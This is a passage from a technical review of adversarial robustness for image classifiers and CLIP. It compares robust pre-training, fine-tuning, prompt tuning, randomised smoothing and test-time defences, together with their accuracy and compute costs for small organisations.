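| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Researchers already build on one another's weights. In February 2025, three of the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench started from the published ConvNeXt-L or Swin-L weights. Attackers can download the weights too, but the figures above account for this because AutoAttack uses the gradients of the network it attacks.

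Anyone who adopts one of these networks also takes on its mistakes. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two robust networks disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two networks' labels. Each of the four networks tested matched an individual person's choice about half the time, no better than chance, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it about 86% of the time. A network can therefore be robust to small changes and still classify images differently from people.

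### Freezing the backbone or updating it

A published ImageNet network recognises ImageNet's 1,000 classes. To use it for other classes, an organisation replaces the last layer and trains the new one on its own images. It also has to decide whether to update the weights in the earlier layers, and whether to adversarially perturb its images during training.

If it freezes the backbone, simple algebra shows why robustness can carry over. Let $h(x)$ be the features of image $x$, and let the score of class $a$ be $w_a\cdot h(x)$, where $w_a$ is a list of weights in the new layer. Suppose that no permitted change to the image moves the features by more than a distance $r$. Then no attack can reduce the lead of class $a$ over class $b$ by more than

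$$\|w_a-w_b\|\times r.$$

If the lead is 3, the two lists of weights are 2 apart and $r$ is 1, the lead can fall by at most 2 × 1 = 2, so it stays at 1 or more and the answer cannot change. With an ordinary backbone, $r$ may be 10, and the same last layer offers no protection. Few-shot learners can therefore fit the last layer to clean images and still be robust, provided that the backbone is robust.

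Adversarial training does not guarantee a small $r$, though. It teaches the backbone to stabilise only the features that separate the original classes. New classes may depend on other features, which an attacker can still move a long way. This would explain why robustness declines when a few-shot classifier is used on a different dataset.

Updating every weight lets the backbone learn features that suit the new classes, but it can also undo the robustness. A loss computed on clean images does not penalise features that change under attack. Prach and Lampert found that faint patterns are useful for ordinary classification on CIFAR-10, so training on clean images is likely to make the network rely on them again. An organisation that updates the whole network should therefore attack its training images, which makes each step take several times as much computation.

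### The largest comparison of fine-tuning choices

The idea of getting robustness from pre-training goes back at least to Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), but for years most comparisons covered a single network design. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares 40 pre-trained backbones with 5 to 90 million parameters. Five were adversarially trained on ImageNet, and the rest had various kinds of ordinary pre-training.

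The team fine-tuned each backbone on six small datasets:

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 1,020 | 10 |
| UC Merced Land Use (aerial views) | 21 | 1,428 | 68 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 37 | 3,128 | 85 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 100 | 3,334 | 33 |
| Caltech101 (everyday objects) | 101 | 5,899 | 58 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 6,922 | 35 |

They used two losses, TRADES and plain adversarial training, and three protocols: training only the last layer for 50 epochs, training all the weights for five epochs, and training all the weights for 50. This gives 40 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 1,440 configurations. They attacked the training images with ten steps at 4/255 in every configuration, including those that trained only the last layer.

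The team then tested each classifier on clean images, on images with accidental damage such as blur or snow, and under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks from AutoAttack. (An ℓ1 limit caps the sum of all the changes.) The team seems to have run only one of AutoAttack's four attacks on each test image, so the accuracies under attack are probably too high to compare with RobustBench's.

The paper adds up the accuracies from the five tests on the six datasets. Dividing each total by 30 gives an average accuracy:

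| Protocol | Best robustly pre-trained backbone | Best other backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only, 50 epochs | 30.4% (DeiT-S) | 27.0% (EVA-02 base) |
| All weights, 5 epochs | 25.8% (ConvNeXt-T) | 24.2% (Swin-B) |
| All weights, 50 epochs | 55.4% (ConvNeXt-B) | 66.0% (ConvNeXt-B) |

Fifty epochs of full fine-tuning did more than twice as well as either of the lower-compute protocols. (The paper reports its best total as 61% and 53% higher than theirs, but their totals are 61% and 53% lower than the best.) On Caltech101 and Land Use, the best classifiers were more than 80% accurate in all five tests.

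### Does robust pre-training win when resources are short?

In the averages above, robust pre-training leads by only 3.4 and 1.6 points under the two low-compute protocols. The team calls it the clear winner there because of a ranking in which a configuration earns points for every rival it beats in each test on each dataset. In that ranking, robust backbones take the first four places after five epochs of full fine-tuning and the first eight when only the last layer is trained.

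Both measures have flaws. Two of the five tests involve no attacker, so a classifier with 67% accuracy on clean and damaged images and 0% under attack would average 27%. The best ordinary backbone with a new last layer also averaged 27%, so it may have had hardly any robustness.

The ranking has the opposite weakness, because it can reward useless classifiers. When only the last layer was trained, a small network called EfficientNet-B0 ranked tenth out of 80 with an average accuracy of 1.8%, no better than guessing on these six datasets. An attack cannot change the output of a classifier that always gives the same answer, so that classifier scores higher under attack than a network that is accurate on unaltered images but gets every attacked image wrong.

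Comparing robust and ordinary versions of the same design, both pre-trained on standard ImageNet, is more informative. The table uses whichever loss gave the higher average:

| Backbone | Last layer only: robust | Last layer only: ordinary | All weights, 50 epochs: robust | All weights, 50 epochs: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 20.6% | 11.6% | 39.3% | 29.6% |
| DeiT-S | 30.4% | 9.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
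| ConvNeXt-T | 25.2% | 14.6% | 49.0% | 52.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 11.3% | 18.7% | 55.4% | 54.7% |
| ViT-B | 5.8% | 14.5% | 30.9% | 41.7% |

When only the last layer was trained, robust pre-training was far better on the first three backbones but worse on the last two, which are about three times as large. Poor tuning is a likely reason. The team allowed 140 minutes to tune each configuration, and a large network gets fewer trials in that time. An average of 5.8%, even with clean images included, looks more like a failed run than a property of the backbone.

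After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, neither kind of pre-training wins consistently. The ConvNeXt-B that reached 66.0% had ordinary pre-training on ImageNet-22k, a much larger collection with about 22,000 classes. The version with ordinary pre-training on standard ImageNet reached 54.7%, about the same as the robust version. Most of the advantage of ordinary pre-training at the top of the table therefore seems to come from more images. The comparison included no backbone adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet-22k, so robust pre-training might win there too.

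### What this means for a small budget

The five-epoch results seem worse than they need to be, because the program updated the weights only once for every 1,042 images. The Flowers-102 training set is smaller than that, so five epochs meant only five updates. On Stanford Cars, they meant about 35. With smaller batches, an organisation could make many more updates for roughly the same computation. The last-layer results have the same problem, because 50 updates may be too few to fit a new layer. Ridge regression and class averages, which few-shot methods use, don't need such updates.

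Full fine-tuning also takes relatively little compute when the dataset is small. Fifty epochs on Flowers-102 with a ten-step attack take about 560,000 pairs of forward and backward passes, less than half as many as one epoch of non-adversarial training on ImageNet. The same fine-tuning on Stanford Cars takes 3.8 million pairs, compared with about 1.6 billion for training a leading robust ImageNet model from scratch.

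The final results for all 1,440 configurations took about one GPU-year on V100s, an older data-centre processor. That averages about six GPU-hours per configuration, though full fine-tuning for 50 epochs presumably took longer. An organisation with one GPU could make several attempts in a week. The team used six more GPU-years for prototypes and early experiments, so finding a good recipe took far more compute than running it.

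An organisation with at least a thousand labelled images should therefore usually update all the weights, and try both a robust backbone and an ordinary one pre-trained on a very large dataset. The choice of loss also matters. The best ConvNeXt-B averaged 66.0% with TRADES, while the same backbone averaged 53.3% with plain adversarial training. TRADES helped convolutional networks and networks that mix convolution with attention, but made little difference on average to pure transformers.

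The team also recommends switching to a different loss after pre-training, but its results are not good evidence that the switch itself helps. It bases the recommendation on five of the six datasets, where the best classifier built on a robust backbone used a different loss from the one used in pre-training. All five robust backbones had been pre-trained with plain adversarial training, so switching always meant using TRADES, which did better in general.

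Small devices need small networks, and the study contains no robustly pre-trained backbone below 25 million parameters. However, CoaT-tiny, a mixed network with 5 to 10 million parameters and ordinary pre-training, did better than one might expect, averaging 52.8% after 50 epochs with TRADES.

These results apply to datasets of at least a thousand images, with more set aside for choosing the settings. Five of the six consist of everyday photographs, and none is medical. With only a few images per class, a frozen robust backbone is still the safer choice, because there is little data for training millions of weights and almost none for checking whether the resulting model is robust.

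### Making CLIP's image encoder robust

CLIP is a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn an input into a list of features, and it was trained to give matching images and captions similar features. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest. An organisation can therefore define a new class by writing its name, without any labelled images, which is called zero-shot classification.

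Ordinary CLIP has almost no resistance to small attacks. Attackers change the image, not the phrases, so researchers adversarially fine-tune the image encoder, usually on ImageNet, and hope the robustness extends to classes outside it.

TeCoA, the first such method, attacks each image so that it moves away from the text of its correct label, then trains the encoder to bring the two back together. If $f_\theta$ is the image encoder and $t_y$ the text features of the correct class, it minimises

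$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ -\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,t_y)\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,t_k)\big)},$$

which is adversarial training with text in place of a last layer. Because the only texts are ImageNet's class names, the encoder may lose what it knew about anything else.

FARE uses no labels or text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $f_0$, and trains the new encoder to give an attacked image the features that the original gave the clean one:

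$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \big\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\big\|^2.$$

This directly reduces the distance $r$ that the features can move. It also keeps the new encoder compatible with everything built on the old one, including the text encoder.

Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, add a third method, QT-AFT. It combines FARE's objective with a second one based on captions of about 50 words, which another AI model writes for each ImageNet picture. They trained all three methods on ImageNet with a mid-sized version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, and tested them on 1,000 images from each dataset at 4/255:

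| Method | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | 16 other datasets, clean | 16 other datasets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 63.3% | 32.8% | 43.3% | 21.8% |
| FARE | 50.6% | 20.0% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| QT-AFT | 51.9% | 19.6% | 51.6% | 25.8% |

TeCoA, which was trained with ImageNet's class names, did best on ImageNet and worst on everything else. FARE or QT-AFT is therefore a better starting point for an organisation whose classes are not in ImageNet.

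The averages combine very different results. QT-AFT's robust accuracy was 69.0% on STL-10, which has ten everyday classes, but only 5.8% on car models and 2.3% on aircraft models. Its accuracy on aircraft was only 12.5% even without an attack, which limited how high its robust accuracy could be.

PCAM, the one medical dataset, contains tissue images, and the task is to say whether each shows cancer that has spread to a lymph node. FARE scored 48.0% both with and without an attack, which almost certainly means that it gave the same answer every time. Without PCAM, FARE's average robust accuracy falls from 22.4% to 20.7%, below TeCoA's 21.8%. QT-AFT scored 51.1% on clean tissue images, hardly better than random guessing. Robust zero-shot classification is therefore no use for such images, and a clinic would have to fine-tune the encoder on labelled examples.

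### The cost of adapting CLIP

Fine-tuning an existing encoder takes only two epochs on ImageNet, so it is much less work than adversarial training from scratch. Waseda and colleagues report these times on A100s, which are data-centre GPUs:

| Job | GPUs | Time | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning ViT-B/16 | 1 | about 10 hours | 0.4 |
| Fine-tuning ViT-L/14 | 4 | about 6 days | 24 |
| Writing captions with an 8-billion-parameter model | 2 | about 10 days | 20 |
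| Writing captions with a 3-billion-parameter model | 1 | 3 days | 3 |

The ten hours do not include generating the captions, which took almost 50 times as much GPU time as the fine-tuning. The smaller captioning model offers a much better trade-off between compute and accuracy, since QT-AFT reached 25.5% average robust accuracy with its captions and 25.8% with the larger model's. FARE and TeCoA need no captions.

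The larger encoder took nearly 60 times as long to fine-tune as the smaller one. On the 12 datasets where Waseda and colleagues tested both, it raised average clean accuracy under QT-AFT from 47.9% to 57.2%, but average robust accuracy only from 22.6% to 24.7%. Few small organisations could justify that much extra computation, but they may not need to do it themselves. TeCoA and FARE weights for ViT-L/14 are publicly available, and Waseda and colleagues used them in their own comparison.

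### Easier tests in some CLIP papers

Robust accuracies for CLIP depend on the test even more than usual. The original TeCoA experiments used a perturbation budget of 1/255 and a two-step training attack. A network that withstands changes of 1/255 may have little protection against changes of 4/255, so Waseda and colleagues retrained TeCoA with a budget of 4/255 and a ten-step attack.

The numerical precision of an attack also affects how robust a model appears. Waseda and colleagues found that attacks computed with 32-bit numbers are much stronger than the same attacks with 16-bit numbers, which an earlier evaluation of FARE had used. A likely reason is that 16-bit arithmetic rounds more of the small gradients to zero, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Anyone checking a downloaded model should run the attack in 32-bit precision, even if the finished system will use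 16-bit numbers to save time.

The choice of attack can greatly change the result. TGA-ZSR, another method for fine-tuning CLIP, kept an average of 15.8% accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255, but only 0.2% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which optimises a different loss. QT-AFT scored 30.1% and 25.2% in the same two tests, so its robustness is much less likely to be an artefact of the attack used. But Waseda and colleagues' version of AutoAttack used only two loss functions and left out the rest of the standard set, and the full test might lower their figures somewhat.

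### Training only the prompt

An organisation with a few labelled images per class can improve a robust CLIP without changing either encoder. In prompt tuning, the words "a photo of a" give way to a short series of learned vectors, followed by the class name as before. Training adjusts only these vectors, which often amount to a few thousand numbers. Adversarial prompt tuning does the same with attacked images. (Some methods tune a prompt at prediction time instead.)

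APT learns 16 such vectors for the text encoder. FAP adds shorter prompts to each of the first nine layers of both the text and image encoders. Both methods start from an image encoder that someone has already made robust, so the robustness does not have to come from the prompt alone.

*Learning What Not to Learn* compares these methods with a newer one, ADAPT, in tests on 11 datasets. The team divided the classes of each dataset into two groups and tuned the prompts on 16 images for each class in the first group. They then tested both groups with 100-step PGD at 4/255. The first row uses TeCoA's encoder with ordinary written prompts and no tuning:

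| Method | Seen classes, clean | Seen classes, robust | Unseen classes, clean | Unseen classes, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompts | 44.5% | 14.6% | 42.2% | 16.1% |
| APT | 58.6% | 27.4% | 30.1% | 11.0% |
| ADAPT | 60.0% | 27.5% | 39.0% | 15.7% |
| FAP | 58.0% | 28.0% | 39.8% | 16.2% |
| ADAPT with prompts in both encoders | 56.8% | 28.5% | 41.4% | 17.8% |

On the seen classes, tuning almost doubled robust accuracy and raised clean accuracy by 12 to 16 points. APT's largest gains were on Flowers-102, where clean accuracy rose from 40.7% to 84.9% and robust accuracy from 14.8% to 49.6%. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, robust accuracy rose almost as much, from 23.5% to 54.8%.

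With one image per class the benefit nearly disappears. ADAPT's robust accuracy was then only 1.9 points higher than that of written prompts.

### Losing robustness on unseen classes

APT reduced robust accuracy on unseen classes from 16.1% to 11.0%. During training, the loss under attack stayed low on seen classes but rose on unseen ones. An organisation that later adds a class by typing its name could lose both accuracy and robustness without noticing.

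The team blames shortcuts, features that happen to separate the training classes but mean nothing for other classes. In their illustration, each point has two coordinates, the first meaningful and the second a shortcut. In training, birds lie around (1.5, 3) and everything else around (−1.5, −3). The second coordinate separates the groups more widely, so a classifier gives it more weight. For example, it might add 1.5 times the first coordinate to 3 times the second and label the point a bird if the total is positive. For new classes the shortcut is reversed, and birds lie around (1.5, −3). The total is 2.25 − 9 = −6.75, so the classifier rejects a bird that the first coordinate alone would have identified.

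ADAPT trains extra "decoy" prompts to soak up such shortcuts. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program attacks a batch of images, using the main prompt.
2. It picks one of two decoy prompts at random and trains it to classify the attacked images, while pushing its text features away from those of the written prompt.
3. It trains the main prompt on the same images, keeping its features close to those of the written prompt and at right angles to those of the decoy.

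The loss for the main prompt is

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} + 30\,\|t-t_0\|_1 + 0.05\,\cos^2(\bar t,\,\bar d),$$

where $t$ and $t_0$ are the text features of the main and written prompts, and $\bar t$ and $\bar d$ are the features of the main and decoy prompts averaged over the classes. After training, the program discards the decoys, so the classifier costs no more to run than one tuned with APT.

The team proves that this can protect unseen classes under certain conditions. Suppose that the written prompts identify a new image by a margin $\gamma$, based on its meaningful features alone. The tuned prompt differs from the written one by at most $\varepsilon_1$, it contains at most $\varepsilon_2$ of any shortcut direction, and the image's own shortcut features have a size of at most $B$. The answer stays correct if

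$$\gamma > 2\varepsilon_1 + 2B\varepsilon_2.$$

The proof assumes that meaningful features and shortcuts occupy separate directions, and that the written prompts contain no shortcuts. It also assumes that the attacked image keeps enough of its meaningful features for a margin of $\gamma$. This last assumption is the difficult one to meet in practice, since written prompts have only 16.1% robust accuracy on these classes.

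The decoys are central to the method, but removing them lowered robust accuracy on unseen classes by only about one percentage point, to 14.8%. ADAPT gains 4.7 points over APT, and most of that seems to come from staying close to the written prompt. ADAPT still does slightly worse on unseen classes than the written prompts do, so it mainly recovers accuracy lost in tuning. An organisation could avoid much of that loss by keeping the written prompts for any class without labelled images.

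The PGD figures slightly overstate robustness. On ten of the datasets, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy on unseen classes from 14.4% to 12.6% for ADAPT and from 15.0% to 12.2% for FAP.

### Does a short prompt save computation?

The team ran these experiments, except those on ImageNet, on RTX 3090s, which are consumer GPUs with 24 gigabytes of memory. A small organisation could therefore run the method on similar hardware. Storing a separate prompt for each task also takes almost no space.

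Computation falls by less than the number of trained values, because every attack step still needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole image encoder. With 50 classes and 16 images for each, 200 epochs with a three-step attack take about 640,000 pairs of passes, slightly more than 50 epochs of full fine-tuning on Flowers-102. FAP trains for only ten epochs, which takes about 32,000 pairs, and its robust accuracy is at least as good as that of APT and ADAPT.

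Full fine-tuning also looks more effective when there are enough images. On the seen classes of Caltech101, the version of ADAPT with prompts in both encoders reached 66.2% robust accuracy with 16 images per class. The best classifier in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* passed 80% at the same ℓ∞ budget, on twice as many classes but with 58 images for each. The backbones and attacks were different, and the attacks in the *Guide* were probably weaker, which may explain part of the gap. A small organisation most needs a comparison of the two approaches on the same images with the same attack, but nobody seems to have made one.

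## Can robustness be added at prediction time instead?

Adversarial training and fine-tuning make a network robust by changing its weights. Other defences leave the weights unchanged and do extra computation on each image at prediction time. Some of these defences need no training, which should suit an organisation with few images. However, every prediction takes longer, and it is hard to tell whether most of these defences work.

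### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can make any classifier that is accurate on noisy images provably robust to small ℓ2 attacks. It makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Because the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the change has little effect on the result.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large a change the vote can withstand. Suppose that the noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Of all possible noisy copies, the classifier assigns a share $p_A$ to the winning class and $p_B$ to the runner-up. The result then stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 size below

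$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on the standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. It is 0 when $p$ is 50%, 2.05 when $p$ is 98% and −2.05 when $p$ is 2%.

For example, suppose $\sigma$ is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels 98% of the copies "cat" and 2% "dog". The radius is 0.125 × (2.05 + 2.05) = 0.51, so no attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can change the answer.

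When the attacker changes the image, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The proof uses the worst case, which is the classifier that would lose the most votes from this move. Among all classifiers that give "cat" 98% of the votes, that is the one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's path. Its share of "cat" votes falls to 80% for a change of size 0.3, 52% for 0.5, and one half for 0.51. Any other classifier that starts at 98% keeps at least as many votes, so the guarantee holds for every network, however complicated.

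Extra noise increases the radius only if the classifier's predictions stay consistent enough under it. If doubling $\sigma$ to 0.5 reduced the winning share from 98% to 85%, the radius would hardly change.

Nobody can compute the two shares exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates them by counting votes, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. The number of copies also limits the radius. If every copy is classified as "cat" and the organisation wants to be 99.9% sure of the certificate, then with $\sigma = 0.25$, 100 copies can certify a radius of 0.37, 10,000 copies 0.80 and 100,000 copies 0.95. According to Prach and Lampert, smoothing usually takes several thousand predictions per image. A simple vote without a certificate can use about ten.

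### Removing the noise with a diffusion model

Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images, so early smoothing methods trained special networks to handle them. In 2020, Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier, but they still had to train the denoiser. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues avoided that training too by using published diffusion models, which are already trained to remove noise.

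A diffusion model expects an image that someone has shrunk slightly towards zero and mixed with a known amount of noise. If the image keeps a share $\alpha$ of its original variance, this matches smoothing noise of size $\sigma$ when

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

The program solves this for $\alpha$, scales the noisy copy by $\sqrt{\alpha}$, and runs the diffusion model once to estimate the clean picture. An ordinary classifier then labels the estimate. Diffusion models normally remove noise in hundreds of small steps, but a single step gave the classifier more accurate images. Carlini and colleagues think this is because each further step adds a little new noise, which can only destroy information about the original.

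On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy considerably for small budgets:

| ℓ2 budget | Cohen and colleagues | Best method before the diffusion model | With the diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57.0% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% |

The classifier in the last column had 88.6% clean accuracy by itself and 82.8% with the noise level that worked best at a budget of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the method certified 76.7% of test images at a budget of 0.25 and 63.0% at 0.5. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised CIFAR-10 images added about 2.5 points.

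These budgets are small compared with the usual ℓ∞ ones. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 size of 1.74, and changing every value of an ImageNet photograph by 4/255 produces one of about 6.1. Even the best smoothing methods in Carlini and colleagues' comparison certify only 39.8% of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ2 size of 1.0 and 23.4% of ImageNet test images at 3.0. Smoothing therefore guarantees almost no robustness to the attacks that most adversarially trained networks face.

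The certificates also take a lot of computing time. Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image. Their A100 GPU processed 825 copies per second, so each image took about two minutes, and the test set of 10,000 images would take two weeks. For ImageNet they used 10,000 copies per image and report "1.5 seconds per image" when the GPU processes 32 at once. One certificate takes about eight minutes if that is the time for all 32, or more than four hours if it is the time for each copy.

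The method avoids the data and compute needed for training only if suitable models already exist. The ImageNet system combines a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million, and the CIFAR-10 classifier was pre-trained on a much larger version of ImageNet. A clinic would need a diffusion model that can remove noise from its own kind of scan without erasing signs of disease. If nobody has published one, the clinic would have to train its own, and it lacks the data to do so.

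### Purification

Diffusion models can also clean an image without a vote, in a method called purification. The program adds enough noise to mask the attacker's change, runs the diffusion model to remove both, and classifies the result. If it adds too little noise, the attacker's change remains. If it adds too much, parts of the picture are lost and the diffusion model has to generate replacements.

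Purification usually runs the diffusion model through its full sequence of steps, which Carlini and colleagues put at several hundred or even a thousand passes per image. That is far fewer than a certificate takes but far more than an ordinary prediction takes. At their CIFAR-10 speed, 300 passes would take about a third of a second, though a single image would take longer because its steps must run one after another. *DiffSmooth* (2023) combines a diffusion model with local smoothing to obtain a certificate without running the full sequence many times.

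Plain purification has a serious limitation in that it provides no certificate of robustness. Nie and colleagues reported strong robustness in 2022, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this result depends on how well existing attack algorithms work.

### Attackers who know about the defence

A prediction-time defence can look robust simply because the attack used to test it doesn't account for it. For example, if a program crops each image at random before classifying it, an attack designed for the full image is less effective because the altered pixels reach the network in different positions. An attacker who knows about the cropping can average the gradient over many random crops to find a change that works for most of them. The same approach works for random noise. If the defence includes an optimisation, the attacker can compute gradients through it or through an approximation of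 it.

Attacks like these are called adaptive, and they have often succeeded. Cohen and colleagues cite several studies from 2017 and 2018 in which stronger attacks broke many defences that had seemed robust. Most of the methods in this section are excluded from RobustBench's leaderboard because its rules restrict randomness and optimisation at prediction time.

Randomised smoothing doesn't have this problem, because its certificate covers every change within the ℓ2 budget, including those chosen by an attacker who knows exactly how the vote works.

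Reported results sometimes show whether a defence without a certificate was tested strongly enough. A network that is attacked directly should do worse under AutoAttack than under plain PGD. If it does better, the attack probably targets something other than the complete system.

### Tuning a prompt for each image

Two methods from 2026 adapt CLIP, a vision-language model, to each image just before classifying it. Both rely on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the image, called augmented views.

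Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, start with five sets of learned prompts for CLIP's image and text encoders. For each image, the method works as follows:

1. A small routing network mixes the five sets into one, depending on the image.
2. The program makes 255 augmented views and keeps the tenth of the 256 images on which CLIP is most confident.
3. It updates the prompts once, so that CLIP becomes more certain of its average answer and the statistics of its internal features move closer to those recorded on clean and attacked ImageNet pictures.
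4. It classifies the image and resets the prompts.

Without the reset, robust accuracy on ImageNet fell from 61.7% to 0.14%, probably because errors accumulated from one attacked image to the next.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation*, present RITA, a method that classifies an image using 64 views of it. RITA treats the views' features as a cloud of points and compares it with a cloud of text features for each class, computed from several prompts. It picks the class whose cloud takes the least total movement to match. RITA also stores views it classified with high confidence and uses them in comparisons for later images.

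These are the average accuracies with a mid-sized CLIP at a budget of 1/255, over 11 datasets for TAME and eight for RITA:

| Attack | TAME's prompts without adaptation | TAME | RITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | not reported | not reported | 50.5% |
| PGD | 25.7% | 51.6% | 52.7% |
| AutoAttack | 10.8% | 54.1% | 55.4% |

TAME adds about 0.17 seconds to each prediction on an H200, a newer data-centre GPU. RITA takes 1.76 seconds per image. Neither method reduces accuracy on clean images.

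The robust accuracies are hard to believe. AutoAttack does much more damage than PGD without adaptation, as it should, but less with adaptation. For RITA the order is completely reversed, and the one-step attack does the most damage. We would expect this if the attacks target CLIP without the defence, and RITA's appendix confirms that they do. TAME's attacker knows the model's weights, but the paper's formula for the attack contains no adaptation step. Tests by Mądry and colleagues showed that attack images are much less effective when they were made to fool a different network.

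Zhu and colleagues also report a test they call adaptive because the attacker takes the augmented views into account. RITA's accuracy was 53.4%, slightly higher than under ordinary PGD, so accounting for the views evidently did not strengthen the attack. In describing the test, they do not mention computing gradients through the matching or the prompt update.

Most of RITA's apparent robustness comes from averaging CLIP's predictions over the views. This averaging alone, without prompt tuning or matching, gives 51.6% accuracy under PGD, but an attacker can target the average directly.

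At an attack budget of 4/255, TAME's accuracy drops to 18.3% with one update per image and 28.8% with four, and RITA's drops to 35.0%. Adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models averaged 22% to 26% at that budget in Waseda and colleagues' tests. Those tests used a different set of datasets, but their attacks were aimed at the model itself, so an organisation that expects a capable attacker has more reason to trust the fine-tuned models.

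### Does extra thinking time help?

Some vision-language models can write out their reasoning before they answer a question about a picture. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra computation makes the models harder to fool. They expected it to help most when adversarial training had already made the model somewhat robust, because a model has to make sense of an attacked image before it can reason about it.

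The experiment compared three versions of a model called LLaVA. One had no adversarial training. Another used an image encoder fine-tuned with FARE at 2/255. The third, Delta2-LLaVA, was adversarially trained at 8/255, both on web images and while learning to follow instructions.

In one experiment, PGD altered a picture to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as "cube" for the shape of a football. The team added a true statement about the object to the prompt, told the model to trust the text if it conflicted with the picture, and repeated the statement up to five times to use more computation. The table gives the average number of PGD steps before the attack succeeded, over four images and three questions about each:

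| Model | 16/255, plain prompt | 16/255, five repeats | 64/255, plain prompt | 64/255, five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| LLaVA with FARE encoder | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | over 100 | over 100 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The longer prompt made little difference to the ordinary model, but at 64/255 it more than doubled the number of PGD steps needed to attack the most robust one. These attacks were adaptive, since PGD ran against the model with the longer prompt in place. However, an attacker can run more steps, so the increase doesn't show that the model is robust. The prompt also revealed the correct answer, which a real classifier wouldn't have.

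The other main experiment is closer to ordinary classification. The models chose among 30 labels for each of 200 pictures that another group had attacked with a budget of 16/255. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy from 38.0% to 44.5% for LLaVA, from 56.0% to 65.5% with the FARE encoder, and from 62.0% to 73.0% for Delta2-LLaVA. McDonald and colleagues emphasise that only the last two gains were statistically significant at their threshold. But the gains amount to 13, 19 and 22 pictures, so the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

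The comparison with unaltered pictures is more convincing. Reasoning helped LLaVA by 12.5 points on unaltered pictures, about twice as much as on attacked ones, while the two robust models gained about the same amount on both. Two much larger models without adversarial training (72 and 90 billion parameters) gained only 5 and 0.5 points on attacked pictures, so size alone does not seem to be enough.

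The second experiment used images made in advance to fool other models. Because no adaptive attack targeted the reasoning itself, the evidence that reasoning adds robustness is weaker than the evidence from the longer prompts. Both experiments still suggest that extra computation at prediction time works best as an addition to adversarial training.

### When does a free defence become more expensive?

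A trained defence takes computation once, while a prediction-time defence takes it for every image. If training takes time $T$, a defended prediction takes $t_d$ and an ordinary prediction takes $t_0$, the two have used the same total after

$$N=\frac{T}{t_d-t_0}$$

predictions. The table applies this to times that various teams have reported, treating $t_0$ as zero because it is tiny by comparison:

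| Prediction-time defence | Extra time per image | Trained alternative | Training time | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing on CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies | 121 seconds | Seven-step PGD (Wong and colleagues) | 69 minutes | 34 images |
| Smoothing on CIFAR-10, vote of ten | 0.012 seconds | Seven-step PGD (Wong and colleagues) | 69 minutes | 340,000 images |
| Smoothing on ImageNet, 10,000 copies | about 8 minutes | One-step training (Wong and colleagues) | 48 GPU-hours | 370 images |
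| RITA | 1.76 seconds | Fine-tuning CLIP (Waseda and colleagues) | about 10 hours | 20,000 images |

These figures are rough because the GPUs differ. The ImageNet row uses the more favourable reading of Carlini and colleagues' timing; under the other, the break-even point is about 12 images. The protection also differs, since a certificate proves robustness within a small ℓ2 budget, while Wong and colleagues' networks withstood the ℓ∞ attacks used to test them.

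At 100 images a day, RITA would use less total computing time than fine-tuning for about the first 200 days. Certifying every image uses more computing time than adversarial training almost immediately, so certification makes sense only for a few important decisions.

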